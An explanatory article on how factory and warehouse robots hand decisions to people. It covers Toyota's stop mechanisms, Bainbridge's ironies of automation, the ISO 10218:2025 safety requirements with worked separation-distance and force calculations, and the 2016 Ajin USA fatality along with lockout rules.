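# Human judgment as a design problem in factory and warehouse robots

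## How a robot hands a decision to a person

An industrial robot is a computer-controlled machine, usually a jointed arm or a wheeled carrier, that moves goods or works on them. Traditionally, an engineer programs each motion in advance and the robot repeats it. An arm might travel to the same point, close its gripper and travel back thousands of times a day. Newer robots use cameras and other sensors to work out what is in front of them, then choose their own motions. Engineers call this physical AI, meaning artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world.

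Both kinds of robot still need people. When parts jam, boxes tear, or a camera loses sight of an object, somebody has to look at the situation and decide what happens next. A handover is the passing of a decision or of control between machine and person, in either direction. Designers have to decide how most of a handover will work long before it happens, because a worker who arrives at a stalled machine can't easily work out the rules for restarting it.

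### The control loop

Every such robot runs on a control loop, in which it repeatedly senses, decides and acts. When an arm picks parts out of a bin, for example, its camera records an image, and software uses the image to estimate where each part lies. The software then predicts the results of different grasps, selects one, plans a path and moves the arm. The next image shows whether the part came out. The monograph *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes several such loops running inside one another at different speeds, from milliseconds for motor commands to minutes or hours for assigning tasks. People can join only the slower loops. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and similar machines, points out that people respond too late for many collisions and losses of balance, so automatic protection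 on the robot itself has to deal with those.

Conventional controllers have long used feedback to hold a process near a set value, so feedback alone does not make a machine physical AI. The Shanghai monograph places machines on a range according to how they respond when conditions depart from those the designer expected. The range runs from an arm that grasps again because a part has shifted to a system that must infer its task from an instruction or a demonstration.

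An engineer who programs a fixed motion can also list most of the ways it can fail and add a sensor to detect each one. When a robot chooses its own motion, nobody has written that list, and the software may not detect a bad grasp until the part slips. The mistake may also be permanent, because a spilled chemical or a broken component can't be reset like a simulated trial. So even a "lights-out" factory, one with no standing staff on the floor, still needs human work. According to *Physical AI*, that work shifts to handling exceptions, supervision and maintenance, and its cost becomes a primary economic variable.

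### Approving, watching and being on call

A person may approve each action before the robot carries it out, which is usually called having a human in the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this person to a gate, because the process produces no decision without the person's contribution. A person may instead watch a robot that acts by itself and interrupt it when something looks wrong, which is usually called having a human on the loop. They compare this person to a switch, because the process runs anyway and the person can only redirect or stop it.

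Requiring a person's approval and allowing a veto can be one line apart in a specification. On an older scale of automation that Baum and Laux discuss, a level 5 computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while a level 6 computer gives the human a limited time to veto it. If the person is away, the level 5 machine does nothing, but the level 6 machine acts when the time runs out.

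When a person is on call, the robot runs unwatched for most of a shift. An event or threshold, called the trigger, starts a handover, and the person becomes a gate for that one decision, meaning the robot waits for their answer. The same person can hold several roles at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. A person can influence the braking only beforehand, by adjusting its thresholds.

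Each arrangement has its own weakness. Approval gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and people who have too many decisions to approve start rubber-stamping them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Watching preserves speed, but the watcher's attention fades, and the watcher needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. When a person is called only when needed, the robot does the monitoring, so nobody is alerted to a fault that the robot fails to detect.

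### The loom and the cord

A simple and much older example of the on-call arrangement is the power loom that Sakichi Toyoda, founder of the Toyota group, developed in 1896. It stopped when the weft, the thread running crosswise through the cloth, broke or ran out. Without this device, a loom keeps feeding the warp, the lengthwise threads, into the fabric with no weft between them, producing damaged cloth, according to Toyota's *The Birth of Jidoka*. The 1905 model also stopped when a warp thread broke. Since nobody had to watch constantly, one operator could run several looms.

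Toyota calls the principle jidoka, which it loosely translates as "automation with a human touch". Its rule is that people first do a job by hand and learn what counts as abnormal in it, and only then build the detection into the machine. The loom, for example, stops whenever a thread breaks because a person decided beforehand that it should.

Problems on an assembly line are often ones that no mechanism detects, such as a part that feels wrong as it goes in. Toyota gave its workers a cord to signal such problems. According to the company's 1992 description, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), a worker who notices an abnormality pulls an overhead rope or pushes a button. A numbered lamp lights on a signboard, called the andon, and a supervisor hurries to that station. The line keeps moving until it reaches the end of one complete job, then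 stops.

A Toyota worker who pulls the cord for help can stop only one segment of the line, not the whole factory as popular accounts claim, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier. The stop comes perhaps 5 to 30 seconds after the pull. If the worker and the team leader fix the problem in that time, a second pull cancels the stop, and most calls end this way. If the segment does stop, small stocks of unfinished cars keep the next one supplied for about ten minutes at most.

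The cord works only if someone is free to respond. Taiichi Ohno, who laid the foundations of Toyota's production system, reportedly gave support staff a rule that his former colleague Takehiko Harada summarized as "When it flashes, go." Harada also warned against giving the team leader routine production work during quiet spells, because a leader in the middle of another job arrives late (Lean Blog, *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?*, 2026).

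In 2007 the BBC reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week. The BBC attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Nobody counted the underlying problems, and the plants surely differed in other ways, but a thousandfold gap is hard to explain by fewer problems at Ford. People kept free to answer these calls also look idle in a company's accounts. According to Liker, as reported by Lean Blog, Ford had created team leaders to answer the calls, but its finance department then announced a comparison with a sister plant that had none, and the role was at risk if it did not prove its value.

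### Five questions

The loom and the cord work because somebody settled five things beforehand. The same five apply to any robot that may need a person.

1. What triggers the handover? On the loom it is a broken thread, which a mechanism can detect. With the cord it is a worker's judgment that something is wrong or that the job will run late. Toyota's automated machining lines use a timing rule: if a part fails to move through its section as expected, a yellow lamp lights.

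2. Who receives it, and what do they see? A team leader sees a station number and little else. That is enough on an assembly line, where the worker who pulled the cord can explain the rest. A robot has no such colleague beside it, so the signal has to carry more. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists the current state, the detected hazard, the active task, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time remaining.

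3. What does the machine do while it waits? The loom stands still, which harms nothing. The assembly line runs on to a fixed point, because an interruption halfway through a job could cause fresh errors. For a robot that is balancing or holding a hazardous object, stopping on the spot may itself be dangerous, and the designer has to find some other waiting state, such as setting the load down.

4. Who may restart it, and after what checks? At Toyota an alarm sounds before a stopped segment moves again, since everyone on it has to get back into step. The survey asks for more in the case of robots: operation should resume only once the original condition is resolved and someone has renewed the machine's authority to act. It also wants a limit on automatic retries, which can pile up wear, delay and work for people.

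5. What is recorded? Ford had a stop cord by 1931, decades before Toyota's first andon, and a control-room operator there noted where each stoppage occurred and how long it lasted. A robot's log needs the software version, the actions it proposed as well as those it executed, and every human intervention, meaning any pause, correction, reset or takeover by a person. Near misses belong in it too.

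### What automation leaves to people

When a thread broke, the loom's operator had a small, familiar repair to make. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described a much worse division of labour in process plants and aircraft cockpits. She begins with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones and need not fit together into a sensible job.

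A person may have to take over when the automatic system fails. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new output level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. The skill fades without use, so an expert who has only monitored for a long period may no longer be able to do this well. Yet a takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does. Someone who takes over suddenly also has little time to learn the current state of the process, whereas operators who controlled plants by hand would sometimes come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

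The other task is watching. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies going back to 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The system therefore needs automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Asking operators to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the computer is used because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen.

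Bainbridge recommends that a system shut itself down where a shutdown is simple and cheap. It should also "fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can recover the process. Operators should control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or else practise on a simulator.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument built on other people's studies, mostly of process control and flying. Researchers have since run experiments on people who supervise robots. The argument applies unevenly to warehouses and factories. Many robots, unlike an aircraft, can stop without much harm, and a worker who clears forty jams a day gets plenty of practice at that task. Bainbridge allows for this, noting that frequent alarms keep operators experienced. The argument applies more strongly as the robot improves, because it calls for help less often and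 the remaining calls are the odd cases. Bainbridge's closing irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

### Judgment left implicit

Many designs rely on human judgment without providing for it. Suppose a manual states that the operator monitors the robot cell and intervenes if necessary. The design then depends on the operator to notice a problem, decide what to do and act. But the manual does not specify what event should trigger an intervention, show that the operator will have enough time to respond, or establish whether the operator has the authority to halt production without asking a manager. These omissions are easy to miss because the sentence about the operator seems to cover them.

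The handoff can fail at any of these points. On Lean Blog, Mark Graban describes a hospital whose "stop the line" mechanism for patient safety sent reports to an email inbox, or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail. Staff had the authority to call, but nobody was assigned to respond. An emergency button is similarly ineffective if the operator lacks the information, training, access or time to use it, which is why *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for human control that is "effective rather than nominal". The survey also warns of shared control in which each party expects the other to act. Baum and Laux similarly interpret the European Union's legal duty of human oversight as requiring a person who is actually prepared to intervene, not just one in the right position.

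To make the judgment explicit, according to the survey, designers should write down, for each condition a system monitors, the assumption at stake, the signal that tests it, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the matter. No such list will cover every case. Bainbridge said the same of operating procedures, and found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Designers can still make sure that a person facing an unlisted case has the time and the right to stop the machine.

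### Authority in advance, and the overloaded approver

In *Why governance is the new infrastructure for physical AI*, a 2026 essay for the World Economic Forum, Ariki Ono, who runs the firm Nexgen Japan, argues that companies should set out in advance who has authority over a robot's decisions. Companies can now copy and update robot skills so quickly, Ono writes, that risk spreads faster than organisations adapt, and a physical accident cannot be undone with a software patch. Ono recommends assigning authority at three levels. Executives should determine which decisions no algorithm may make. System designers should specify which decisions the machine makes and which need human approval, as well as the rules for stopping and the safe states. Workers on the floor should have a clear right to override the machine, usable controls, and ways to escalate a problem without being penalised.

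The essay argues about priorities but offers no case or measurement to show that the scheme works. The Dearborn figures give some support to its last requirement, because workers there had a cord but rarely pulled it.

If a company meets the demand for human authority by having people approve everything, it may simply move the risk from an automated decision to "an overloaded employee", according to Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model*. After hundreds of accurate recommendations, people stop examining them and their approval becomes a formality. Even someone who tries to examine every recommendation cannot keep up with a single robot if it proposes a pick every six seconds and a proper check takes ten.

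The article draws on executives of companies that sell automation and have an interest in fewer approvals, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the same point about rubber-stamping. The objection does not really apply to Ono, who asks companies to settle where approval is mandatory, not to require it everywhere. Manufacturing Today proposes sorting decisions by consequence, reversibility and uncertainty. Routine decisions would go ahead within limits, unusual ones would go to a person with enough context to judge them, and the machine would lose some freedom again when its data or surroundings change. The sorting is difficult because the same action can change category within an hour. Stopping a machine may be harmless during a planned changeover but disastrous during a time-sensitive process.

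## The industrial robot standard ISO 10218:2025

Toyota decided for itself when a loom should stop and who could restart it. A factory that installs a robot arm today inherits many such decisions, because arm makers around the world design to ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The standard requires robots to have functions that settle questions someone might otherwise have to decide beside a moving machine, such as how fast it may go when a person is within reach.

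The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published the current edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces the earlier editions. The first, in 2006, covered only the robot. A second part, on installation, followed in 2011. In 2016 ISO issued a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, for robots that share their working space with people.

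### The robot, the application and the cell

Part 1 of the standard applies to the robot as its manufacturer ships it. The arm has no tool or task at that point, so Part 1 treats it as an incomplete machine. Part 2 applies to what somebody then builds with it. Roberta Nelson Shea, who leads the working group behind the standard and works for the robot maker Universal Robots, explains the two main terms, "application" and "cell", in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025). An application includes the robot's gripper or other tool, the workpieces, the task program and the intended use. It becomes a cell once safeguards protect people from it. These can include a fence, a light curtain, a laser scanner or the robot's own safety functions.

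The company that assembles the cell is called the integrator. A factory that buys an arm and installs it itself also has to meet Part 2, and Nelson Shea warns that such buyers may not realise this.

The same robot arm can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. The introduction to Part 2, in the British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), contrasts a small but harmful hot metal bolt with a large but harmless box of paper tissues. The standard therefore avoids the term "collaborative robot", the industry's usual name for light arms sold to work beside people, and treats collaboration as a property of the application rather than the robot. An arm that stops at a light touch can still injure someone if its gripper holds a blade. The manufacturer can supply functions that make shared work possible, but it does not know what the arm will carry or where people will stand, so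 only the integrator can check whether the finished application is safe for people to work alongside.

### What the 2025 revision changed

The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Its largest effect is on safety functions, the control functions whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Nelson Shea reports that the 2011 edition of Part 1 required just a few, while the new one requires more than 20. They include limiting the arm's speed, checking that a stopped arm stays still, and limiting the distance it needs to stop. A careful reader could find much of this implied in the old text, and manufacturers already offered some of the functions, but according to Nelson Shea, every manufacturer had gaps to fill.

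The old edition set one grade of reliability for safety-related controls in general. The new one lists the safety functions in an annex and gives each a default grade. A designer who wants a different grade has to do and document a more thorough risk assessment, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. Very weak robots, which pose no significant hazard on a reasonable assessment, now form Class I and have lighter control requirements, while all other robots are in Class II. Part 1 includes a test of an arm's maximum force, so a manufacturer cannot simply declare its robot weak.

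Most of ISO/TS 15066, which covers work shared by people and robots, moved into Part 2 of the standard. Both parts also gained requirements on cybersecurity where it affects safety. An intruder who reaches a robot's controller over a network might raise a speed limit or shrink a protected zone, undoing a decision the integrator made to keep people safe. With these additions, Part 1 grew from 50 pages to 95 and Part 2 from 72 to 223, according to the American National Standards Institute.

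### Where countries had adopted it by late 2026

ISO cannot impose its standards. National and regional bodies adopt them, sometimes with changes, and laws or contracts may then refer to them. The European Committee for Standardization adopted both parts of ISO 10218:2025 unchanged in early 2025. Its members, including the United Kingdom, must withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025).

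On 7 September 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of the standard to the list of harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive. Authorities presume that a machine built to a listed standard meets the legal safety requirements that the standard covers. The same decision repeals the list on 20 January 2027, when a new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive.

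In the United States, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade body, published its version in October 2025 as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. It adds a third part for companies that use robot cells. American and Canadian experts wrote this part because ISO standards do not address users, according to Robotics 247's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*. Canada's edition, CSA Group's *CSA Z434-2026* (2026), adopts both ISO parts with national deviations. It also has a part on end users' responsibilities, according to *New CSA Z434 Robot Standard*, a briefing from WSPS, a workplace safety organisation in Ontario.

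### Entering a cell: the key, the speed limit and the switch

Suppose an arm keeps picking up parts slightly off centre, and a technician has to enter the cell to correct the position. The technician will use most of the standard's devices in turn.

The first is the mode selector. In automatic mode, the robot runs its program while safeguards keep people away from it. In manual mode, a person moves it directly, usually with a handheld control unit called a teach pendant. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes a selector that locks in each position, for example with a removable key, and allows only one mode per position. Access codes can replace the key. The technician turns the selector to manual and takes the key into the cell, so a colleague who finds the line stopped can't put the robot back into automatic. The company decides beforehand who may change the mode by choosing who gets a key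 or code.

Manual mode normally runs at reduced speed, which Part 2 caps at 250 millimetres per second, and the integrator may set a lower limit. An arm at that speed travels 12.5 centimetres in half a second, compared with 50 centimetres at 1 metre per second, so the technician has some chance to notice a wrong movement and step back. Somebody in a hurry would often misjudge how fast a robot should be allowed to move next to a person, and the cap removes that decision from the technician. ANSI also lists a high-speed manual mode, in which a technician can check a program at closer to production speed.

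To move the arm, the technician has to hold a three-position enabling switch on the pendant lightly in its middle position and press another control. Releasing the switch or squeezing it hard prevents motion. The hard-squeeze position exists because a frightened person may either let go or clench, and a two-position switch would keep the arm moving if they clenched. After a hard squeeze, the technician has to release the switch fully before holding it in the middle will permit motion again.

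The designers have thus decided how the machine should respond to a startled hand, and that it should stop without a person's continuous consent. Baum and Laux's gate, the person without whom nothing happens, normally approves each action once, but here the technician must keep approving for as long as the machine moves.

Robots in a production line also take commands from elsewhere, such as a line controller or a computer in another building. While the technician has local control from the pendant, the single-point-of-control rule prevents any other source from starting the robot or taking that control away. Without this rule, two people could each give a sensible command, and the combination could injure somebody. The rule establishes in advance that the person within reach of the arm is in charge.

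### Three reasons to stop and three ways of doing it

The standard distinguishes stops by their purpose. Operators use a normal stop at the end of a shift, for instance, and it should bring the robot to rest without releasing its load. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition newly requires this stop as a safety function, partly because operators who lack a convenient ordinary stop tend to misuse the emergency button. The safety system triggers a protective stop by itself, as when someone breaks a light beam or the technician releases the enabling switch. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button, and it ends every hazardous function of the machine.

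For a protective stop, the integrator decides in advance what counts as too dangerous, so nobody has to notice the danger at the time. An emergency stop relies on someone nearby to notice, but that person needs no one's permission to use it. The standard sets a higher default reliability for the protective stop than for the emergency stop. This makes sense because the emergency stop is a backup for cases where other measures have failed, and it helps only if somebody sees the danger in time to press the button.

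How the arm stops is a separate choice. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once. Brakes then catch the arm, which may leave its planned path as it slows.
- Category 1 uses the motors to slow the arm under control, and cuts their power once it has stopped.
- Category 2 also slows the arm under control but leaves the power on, so the motors hold the arm in place.

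An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A protective stop may also be category 2, provided that a safety function monitors the stopped arm and cuts the power if it moves. The 2025 edition calls this monitored standstill. It suits a station where a worker reaches in every minute to load a part, because the robot can resume from where it stopped.

The stop category an integrator picks also determines the state the robot waits in. Category 0 depends on the fewest components and works even if the motor control has failed, but the hard stop can shake a heavy part loose. Category 1 keeps the arm on its path but relies on the motors for a little longer.

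### Looking before restarting

The technician corrects the position, leaves the cell and closes the gate. The robot must not start just because the gate has closed, since a sensor on the gate can't detect whether a second person is still inside. Someone first has to press a reset button, which only permits a start. A separate command then starts the robot.

ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related control systems, requires the reset button to be outside the danger zone, in a place with a good view for checking that nobody is in the zone. Pressing it must take a deliberate action. In placing the button, the integrator therefore decides that a person will look into the cell before every restart. If a pillar or a stack of pallets hides one corner, the integrator needs another measure, such as a scanner covering that corner or an additional button inside the cell that the last person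 out has to press.

The reset rule has a weakness that Bainbridge would recognise, because the button detects a press but not whether the worker looked first. A worker who resets the same cell forty times a day may well stop looking. The check also covers only people, so a worker can reset the cell correctly after a jam while the jam is still there. The rule does not protect someone working inside the machine either. Lockout is meant to protect them, by cutting the machine's energy supply and locking it off.

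### Keeping a distance

A fence with a gate is a poor fit for work that people and robots share, because someone would have to go through the reset routine every few minutes. Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far away people are, and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. The integrator has to calculate the minimum safe distance between a person and the robot.

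The person keeps walking while the system reacts and the arm brakes, and the arm keeps moving too. ISO/TS 15066 adds these movements together, and in the 2025 edition the separation distance has a binding annex of its own in Part 2. The formula in the 2016 specification is:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sp is the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time.
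- Sh is how far the person moves from the moment of measurement until the robot has stopped.
- Sr is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake, while the sensor and controller react.
- Ss is how far the robot moves while braking.
- C allows for how far a body part can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it.
- Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and of the robot.

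In one example, a person approaches a robot at 1.6 metres per second, the brisk walking pace designers assume when they do not measure the person's speed. The robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes at a constant rate and stops in 0.3 seconds. The last three terms total 0.2 metres.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
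| Person walks | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot moves before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot moves while braking | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 m |
| Reach and measurement errors | given | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 1.09 m |

The calculation divides by two because the arm slows at a constant rate, so its average speed while braking is half its starting speed. If the gap falls to 1.09 metres, the robot has to begin its stop.

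More than half of the distance comes from the person's walking, so the quickest way to reduce it is to shorten the time the robot needs to stop. With the same brakes, a robot that has already slowed to 0.25 metres per second stops in 0.075 seconds and needs a distance of only 0.51 metres. Integrators therefore often set zones so that the arm slows when a person enters the outer one and stops only if the person comes closer. A slow sensor increases the distance, by 26 centimetres to 1.35 metres if the reaction takes 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1.

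Such a calculation depends on an accurate stopping time. Part 1 of the standard has a binding annex on how manufacturers measure stopping time and distance, and safety functions can keep the robot within a set limit for each. The standard has no similar safeguards for the assumed walking speed. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds of the first example, more than the whole protective distance. Because the designers assumed that people in a factory walk, a company that relies on the walking speed needs to make sure that nobody runs.

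ISO/TS 15066 allows the robot to resume by itself when the person steps back beyond the protective distance. The trigger, the waiting state and the restart are set in advance, so no one makes a decision at the time. The sensors can replace a person's look through the fence because they monitor the whole area continuously, whereas a gate switch registers only that someone opened the gate.

### When the robot may touch a person

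Some applications use power and force limiting, which allows the robot to bump into someone as long as the contact stays below limits for force and pressure. Force limits tend to matter for broad, padded surfaces, and pressure limits for edges and small parts, which concentrate the same force on less skin.

Part 2 distinguishes two kinds of contact, according to IBF Solutions. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand against a table, and the person can't pull away. In transient contact, it pushes a body part that is free to move. The 2016 specification set the clamping limit at 140 newtons for the hand and chest and 65 newtons for the face, and allowed twice that force for a brief push against the hand or chest. It also called for designers to prevent contact with the head wherever they reasonably could. For the pressure limits, researchers at the University of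 Mainz pressed on 29 points of the body in 100 healthy adults and noted when the pressure became painful.

An engineer has to turn such a force into a speed that the robot can keep to. ISO/TS 15066 treats a free collision as two masses meeting with a spring between them, the spring being the give of the body. The highest permissible relative speed is then

v = F ÷ √(μ × k)

where F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the two masses through 1/μ = 1/mH + 1/mR. For mH, the specification gives 40 kilograms for the chest and 0.6 for the hand. For mR, the engineer takes half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus the load.

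An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 5-kilogram load has an mR of 15 kilograms. The formula allows it to move at about 0.54 metres per second against a chest with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a limit of 280 newtons for a brief push. The same force limit allows about 1.35 metres per second against a free hand, which is stiffer, at 75 newtons per millimetre, but so light that the arm knocks it aside. If the hand has a table behind it, the lower clamping limit applies and this formula no longer does. The integrator therefore has to know where hands will be and what lies behind them, as well as how fast the arm moves. These limits also involve a judgment, made by someone other than the worker who is hit, about how much discomfort at work is acceptable.

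Part 2 also covers hand-guided control, a form of shared work in which a person leads the arm by a handle and so decides its path directly.

### How reliable each function must be

A speed limit is of little use if the circuit that enforces it fails unnoticed. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e, according to how often a dangerous failure may occur. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to work when needed.

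| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Default use in ISO 10218:2025 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | |
| b | 3 to 10 | Usual level for Class I robots |
| c | 1 to 3 | Emergency stop |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | Protective stop, enabling switch, reduced speed |
| e | Below 0.1 | |

The default uses come from a table by IBF Solutions that covers only some of the functions. At level d, a function that runs day and night would fail dangerously less than once in 114 years on average. That allows almost nine such failures a year across 1,000 robots running all year. Few would injure anyone, because an injury requires a person to depend on the function before a self-check or an inspection finds the fault. The level also sets requirements for how engineers design and test the system, including its software.

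A reliable safety function can still enforce a wrong decision. If an integrator enters 1,500 millimetres where the risk assessment called for 150, a function at performance level d will enforce 1,500. Part 2 of the standard addresses this problem in separate clauses on how people set the parameters of safety functions and how they verify those settings afterwards. A failure rate is also a poor measure when the safety function is a learned model, because the model can overlook a person while every component works. European law has begun to address this second problem.

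### What the standard leaves to others

A robot can satisfy every rule described so far and still do its job badly. For example, an arm may be about to lift a torn carton of glass jars with nobody within three metres. The jars will fall, but the arm is below its speed limit and no light beam is broken, so no safety function stops it. ISO 10218 protects people from a robot's motion and does not address whether the robot should attempt the task. This is a reasonable boundary for a standard that has to cover welding, painting and packing, but it means that compliance doesn't prove a company has provided for human judgment. Somebody still has to decide when the robot should ask about a doubtful carton, whom it should ask, and what that person needs to see.

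The rules also rely heavily on the assumption that a stopped robot is safe. This is usually true for an arm bolted to the floor, and the standard deals with several exceptions. An arm that stops while pressing someone against a table keeps pressing, so both parts of the standard cover ways to move it without drive power. Other clauses deal with holding position, losing power and keeping a grip on the load. Both parts exclude loads whose nature could make them dangerous to handle, such as molten metal and acids, and stopping halfway with some of these may be worse than finishing the movement. A robot that balances on two legs is a harder case, because it falls over when its motors lose power.

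The standard also excludes mobility. If a manufacturer mounts an arm on a wheeled platform, Part 1 applies to the arm but not to the hazards of driving it around, according to the scope that CSA Group reprints. Part 2 has the same exclusion. Other standards cover driverless trucks, so an integrator has to combine two sets of rules and check what happens when the arm and platform move at the same time. The separation formula still works in principle, but the robot's speed and stopping distance now have to include the platform's.

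The standard covers the people who respond to a stopped robot in less detail than the machine. Part 2 specifies what integrators should put in the instruction handbook, including what to do in abnormal situations, but ISO leaves the duties of the factory that runs the cell to others. Neither part guarantees that anyone will be free to respond when the arm halts, or that a supervisor will accept the lost production. An emergency button can go as unused as the cord at Dearborn. The third parts in the United States and Canada are meant to fill this gap.

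Neither part of ISO 10218:2025 has a clause devoted to logging stops and interventions. Such a log could help a factory find a badly placed scanner that halts the arm whenever someone walks past, or a technician who keeps squeezing the enabling switch in alarm.

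## A worker killed while clearing a fault at Ajin USA

Ajin USA makes car parts for Hyundai and Kia in Cusseta, Alabama. It had a written procedure for locking out its robots before anyone entered a cell. On 18 June 2016, a group of workers and supervisors entered a cell without following the procedure to clear a fault. A robot started, and its arm crushed Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, against another machine. She died the next morning.

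These robots welded and moved parts on a production line. They were not physical AI, but any robot may need the kind of handover that happened here, in which a machine stopped and people had to go and see why. The fullest public account is *Decision and Order*, a February 2023 ruling by a judge at the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, the independent body that hears employers' challenges to safety citations. The judge had testimony, security-camera footage and the company's guilty plea from a separate criminal case.

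### Ninety seconds at cell A900

Elsea worked on a line where robots in a row of enclosed cells welded dashboard assemblies. Sensors in the cells detected whether a part was in place. Welding dust stuck to the sensors, so workers regularly went in to wipe them clean.

That day a sensor fault stopped a machine in cell A900. According to a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, reprinted by Portside as *Inside Alabama's Auto Jobs Boom*, a screen showed "Stud Fault" and the team called maintenance, but nobody came. An hour into the camera recording, several employees and the assembly manager gathered at the cell and went in through its front gate. A line supervisor followed within a minute. Elsea entered about half a minute after the supervisor, and the arm struck her within seconds, while she stood a foot and a half from one of her supervisors. The whole sequence took about 90 seconds. The camera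 did not capture the blow, so the judge worked out its timing from the reactions of employees at the control panel outside.

Accounts differ on who was in the cell. Bloomberg describes Elsea going in with a tool to clear the fault herself, while the U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016) says she entered with three co-workers. The judge's account, which says two supervisors were already inside, deserves more weight because it follows the video.

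A robot waiting for a signal can look exactly like one that is switched off. The robots at Ajin had stopped moving but still had power, and nobody had locked out the electrical, hydraulic or pneumatic supplies.

The official documents don't identify what restarted the robot. Bloomberg implies that it restarted because of something Elsea did to it. That is plausible, because a witness told the court that the robots move a welded piece on when they receive a sensor signal, and clearing the fault may have triggered that signal. A command from the control panel would also explain the restart. Employees were standing at the panel, but no document records any of them touching it. A log from the robot's controller might settle the question, but the judge's reconstruction relies on camera footage.

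According to Bloomberg, a co-worker pressed the emergency stop, but the arm kept Elsea pinned and nobody present knew how to make it release her. The team leader fetched a maintenance technician from another part of the plant, but the technician did not know either. Emergency crews arrived several minutes later and locked out the power. ISO 10218 covers ways to move an arm without drive power, but they help only if somebody on the shift knows them.

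### The lockout rule, step by step

The federal lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, applies to servicing and maintenance during which a machine could hurt someone by starting unexpectedly or releasing stored energy. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the labor department's workplace safety agency, publishes the text as *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019). The rule requires employers to write a procedure for each machine, train people in it and inspect its use at least once a year. Locking out a machine takes six steps.

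1. Prepare. The worker establishes which kinds of energy the machine uses and how to control each of them.
2. Shut the machine down in an orderly way, so that the stop itself creates no new hazard.
3. Isolate it by operating every device that physically cuts off an energy supply, such as a disconnect switch or a valve. Push buttons and selector switches do not count.
4. Lock each of those devices in the off position. When several people work together, each adds a personal lock.
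5. Release or restrain stored energy, for instance by venting compressed air or propping up a raised part.
6. Verify that the machine is really isolated before starting work.

To restart the machine, workers check that it is intact and everyone is clear, and then each person removes their own lock. The machine cannot run until the last lock is off. The number of locks shows how many people are at risk, which a reset button does not show.

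Ajin's version had seven steps. In the first three, the worker used the control panel to put the robots on hold and into manual mode. The worker then opened the rear gate, which sounded a buzzer and disabled the robots through an electrical interlock, a switch that responds to the gate's position. Everyone who entered had to hang a lock on the gate to keep it from closing. OSHA disputed that people used this procedure, but not that it existed.

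The rule exempts minor servicing during normal production, such as small adjustments and tool changes, if the work is routine, repetitive and integral to production and other measures protect the worker effectively. OSHA's *Relationship of 1910.147, The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout) Standard* describes that protection as proper guarding of danger zones.

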